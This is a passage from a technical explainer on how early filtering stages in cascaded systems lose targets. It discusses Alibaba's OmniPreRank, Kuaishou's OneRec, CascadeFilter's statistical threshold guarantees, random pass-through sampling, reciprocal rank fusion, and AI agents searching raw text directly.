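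### Letting the early stage keep more

An early stage loses fewer targets if it passes on more items, but the later stage then needs more computation. OmniPreRank, the Alibaba advertising system described earlier, reduces this computation by using one model for two rounds of scoring. The first round runs one of the model's four layers on up to 16,000 ads. Bids and business rules then help cut these to 2,000. The second round runs the other three layers on the remaining ads, starting from intermediate results kept in memory, and sends 400 ads to the final ranker.

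Keeping those results reduces the arithmetic by only 9% compared with starting again. But the system also avoids fetching and preparing the ads' data a second time, so each processor can handle 62.5% more batches of ads.

To measure what the first round loses, Kou and colleagues compared its selection with the 400 ads that the full model would choose if it scored all 16,000. They also tested different cutoffs on live traffic. The last column gives the added delay for the slowest 1% of requests, compared with keeping 1,000 ads.

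| Ads kept after the first round | Full model's choices lost, out of 400 | Revenue per thousand ads, compared with the old system | Added delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 12 | +1.77% | – |
| 2,000 | 4 | +2.14% | 1.3 ms |
| 4,000 | 2 | +2.31% | 6.5 ms |

Running the full model on every ad raised revenue by 2.35% but would need 54% more prediction machines than the old system. OmniPreRank needs 37% fewer machines and keeps 91% of the revenue gain.

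The count of lost ads probably understates the early errors, because both rounds depend on the same first layer. If that layer represents an ad badly, the full model may also score it low, and the comparison will not count the ad as lost. Both rounds also learned only from ads that had reached the final ranker, so the selection bias described earlier remains. OmniPreRank also cannot recover ads that retrieval left out of the 16,000.

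### Replacing the cascade with one model

Kuaishou has gone further with OneRec, a single generative model that handles retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model raised watch time by 1.6%.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version in which each video has three codes, from general to specific, based on its content and on which videos tend to appeal to the same users. The model takes a user's viewing history and generates the codes of a video that might suit them, much as a language model generates words. The system then looks up the video. An optional last step uses predicted rewards to choose among the results.

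By June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version. Time spent in the two apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, respectively. OneRec's operating costs were 10.6% of those of the old pipeline, which had used more than half of its serving resources for communication and storage.

Some filtering remains inside the model. Once it has generated a first code, it can no longer reach videos that start with a different code, so a wrong first code has the same effect as an early error. Generating several alternatives reduces this risk but does not remove it. The model also compresses a user's history of up to 100,000 videos, first into at most 2,000 entries and then into 128 vectors. This compression could lose an occasional interest in baking.

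OneRec is also harder to audit in one respect, because it produces no list of discarded candidates and an auditor would have to sample the whole catalogue. A single model also does not solve the problem of missing feedback, since users can still respond only to the videos they see.

Replacing everything at once is not always practical. Kou and colleagues chose a gradual approach because advertising systems tie each stage closely to bidding, filtering and business rules.

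### Choosing thresholds with a guarantee

A designer who keeps the cascade can use a labelled sample to choose its thresholds, with a statistical limit on the errors. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions such as whether a review mentions a billing problem. A small model first answers from a few extracted passages. If its confidence score is below a threshold, it tries again with the full document. If the new score is below a second threshold, GPT-5.5 decides. A confident but wrong "no" from the small model is an early error, because GPT-5.5 never examines that document.

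The method chooses the two thresholds as follows:

1. Run the small model and fix a grid of up to 32 first thresholds and 64 second thresholds, or 2,048 pairs.
2. Draw a random sample of documents and have GPT-5.5 answer the question for each one.
3. For each first threshold, test the second thresholds from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails.
4. Choose the cheapest pair that passed. If none passed, use GPT-5.5 for every document.

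The test in step 3 works like a series of bets, one per document, that the cascade will agree with GPT-5.5. The stake starts at 1, grows with each agreement and shrinks with each disagreement. A pair passes if the stake reaches 640. The bets are designed so that a pair has at most a 1 in 640 chance of passing if the cascade disagrees with GPT-5.5 on more than 10% of all documents.

Testing many second thresholds adds no risk, because the method cannot approve any bad pair in a sequence without first approving the earliest bad one. With 32 sequences, the total risk of approving a bad pair is at most 32/640, or 5%. Therefore, with at least 95% probability, the chosen cascade will agree with GPT-5.5 on at least 90% of the documents in that collection.

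When the documents being sought are rare, a cascade could meet the 90% agreement target by always answering "no", which would give it zero recall. And if GPT-5.5 is itself wrong about 5% of the documents, 90% agreement with it guarantees only 85% accuracy.

In one of the researchers' tests, which involved identifying travel-booking dialogues that ended in a cancellation, high accuracy hid poor results on a rare class. The cascade was 90.7% accurate, but its average F1 score over the "yes" and "no" classes was 0.594. These figures imply an F1 score of only about 0.24 for the rare "yes" class, which could reflect misses, false alarms or both.

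He and colleagues also ran the whole procedure 20 times on each of 13 tasks. Agreement fell below 90% in 9 of the 260 runs, or 3.5%, within the 5% limit. But six of those failures came in the 20 runs on the cancellation task, where a 5% risk of failure would produce about one. The researchers say they still have to check these counts against their logs, so the mathematics is better established than the software's performance.

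A screening stage needs a limit on missed targets instead. BARGAIN, an earlier method, has a version with a recall guarantee, as He and colleagues note. A team can get such a guarantee simply by labeling random items until it has found 59 targets, then setting the threshold at the lowest score among them. By the same arithmetic as for the Target rule, the chance that the stage will keep less than 95% of all targets is then under 5% (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048). If 1% of items are targets, this takes about 5,900 labels. A single target with a very low score could force the stage to pass nearly everything to the next stage, but with 93 targets the team can use the second-lowest score and keep the same guarantee.

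### Why a guarantee lapses

A guarantee of this kind covers only the collection from which the sample came, not later data, which may contain a different mix of items. In the earlier example, a stage passes on 95% of obvious violations and 20% of disguised ones. If people learn to disguise half of their violations instead of a fifth, the stage's recall falls from 80% to 57.5%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

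He and colleagues therefore require a new random sample for each new collection, or for each period if documents arrive continuously. Changing the model or its prompt also requires a new test, much as Microsoft had to keep refitting its corrected ad scores.

The risk of failure also adds up across repeated tests. If a team certifies 20 batches with a 5% risk of failure each, it should expect about one of the guarantees to fail. To keep the total risk at 5%, it would have to allow only 0.25% per batch, which takes more labels.

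### Sending some discards through at random

With *random pass-through*, the system continually sends a small random share of its discards to the later stage and records each item's chance of selection. This can reveal that this month's discards contain something new, which a threshold set on last month's sample cannot do.

Suppose the imaginary moderation system handles 100,000 posts a day and screens out 97,000 of them, including 200 violations. If it passes on a random 1% of the screened-out posts, the later stage receives 970 more posts. At one cent each, checking them costs $9.70 a day, compared with $30 for the 3,000 posts it already checks. The extra posts will contain about two violations a day, and the later stage will recognise nine in ten of them.

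After 30 days, the team has spent $291 and found about 54 violations. Each one represents 100 missed violations, so the team estimates a total of 5,400, or 180 a day. The true figure is 200 a day. The estimate is too low because the later stage misses a tenth of the violations it receives. Chance alone would also typically move the estimate by about 14%.

Random pass-through directly recovers only about 1% of the lost violations. Its main benefit is a steady supply of labels for measuring and retraining the early stage. The team can find more violations by varying the chance of selection. If the highest-scoring 5% of discards contain 95% of the missed violations, passing on 10% of those discards and 0.5% of the rest would find about 19 violations a day instead of two, with almost the same number of items passed on. The team would then weight each violation by the inverse of its recorded chance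 of selection, counting it as 10 or 200.

Engineers already do something similar when they train pre-ranking models. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers commonly take a random sample of the pre-ranker's candidate ads and train the pre-ranker to copy the ranking model's order. No user has to see these ads. But if the ranking model makes the same mistakes as the pre-ranker, its scores will not reveal them, so people should label part of the sample.

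The possible harm depends on what happens to the extra items. In the moderation example, the later stage wrongly removes 30 of the 2,200 harmless posts it receives. At that rate, it would wrongly remove another 13 posts a day, though the actual number would probably be smaller because discarded posts look less suspicious.

In a recommender, users have to see the extra items. First-stage videos had a 29% click rate in Kuaishou's test, so giving one place in 100 to a random one would lower the overall click rate from 56% to about 55.7%. The average loss is small, but some users would get a very poor recommendation, so the system should sample only from videos that have passed its safety checks. When a filter removes hazardous text from training data, any text passed through at random should be examined further and never automatically used in training.

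### Searching in parallel

A system can also give every item more than one way through the early stage. If two search methods each miss 20% of the relevant documents and their misses are independent, only 4% are missing from both lists. The gain shrinks if the methods tend to miss the same documents. Word matching and embeddings make a useful pair because they tend to miss different ones.

The system then has to merge the two lists. CascadeFilter does this when it looks for useful passages in a document, using a formula called *reciprocal rank fusion*:

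score = 1 / (60 + rank in word search) + 1 / (60 + rank in embedding search)

Suppose the passage with the answer ranks 140th in the embedding search but 2nd in the word search. Its score is 1/200 + 1/62, or about 0.021, which places it above any passage that ranks 35th or lower in both lists. A system that used only the embedding search and kept 100 passages would have dropped it. But a merged list still needs a cutoff, and passages that rank fairly well in both searches can push out one that only one search found.

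When He and colleagues removed this merging step, average accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 93.4%, but the estimated cost per document rose by 12%. Accuracy may have fallen so little because CascadeFilter sends uncertain cases to a stage that examines the whole document, so a system without such a fallback might lose more accuracy.

### Appeals and reports

Appeals and user reports can also return a lost item to review, but a second screening stage can easily stop them, as it did with the reports about the Ronaldo video. A platform could reserve some reviewing time for a random sample of low-priority reports. It could also check the original post whenever it disables an advertisement made from it.

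### Agents that search the raw text

An AI agent whose first search misses a document can search again with different words. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents that do this without a search index. The agents used ordinary command-line tools to find exact words or patterns in the files, combine several conditions and open the text around a match. No earlier stage had narrowed the collection to a short list of documents.

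The researchers compared this approach with embedding search on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both.

| Method | Correct answers | Total cost | Cost per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedding search | 69.0% | $1,440 | $1.73 |
| Direct search of the raw text | 80.0% | $1,016 | $1.22 |

The agent with direct search correctly answered 176 questions that the agent with embedding search got wrong. Embedding search had found none of the documents containing the evidence for 34 of these questions, some for 83, and all for 59. Missing documents could therefore explain up to two-thirds of the failures, but in the rest the agent had found the evidence and failed to use it.

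In a smaller test of 100 questions with a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano, direct search answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 45% for embedding search. It did better even though it found, on average, only 28% of the evidence documents for each question, compared with 57% for embedding search. Li and colleagues conclude that direct search's main advantage was letting the agent examine a promising document closely. Direct search cost about 10 cents per question, twice as much as embedding search. A version limited to reading files and matching text patterns cost less than 4 cents per question and still answered 61% correctly.

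The two agents in the main comparison also ran in different software, so the search method may not explain the whole difference. An agent that searches for exact words can still miss a document that uses a synonym the agent never tries.

Direct search also became much less effective as the collection grew. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the original 100,000 documents and repeated 100 of the questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points, while the average number of tool calls rose from 39 to 87 and the cost more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent reached its limit on tool calls in 20 of the 100 questions. For a collection of millions, an index is still more practical for finding a first useful document.
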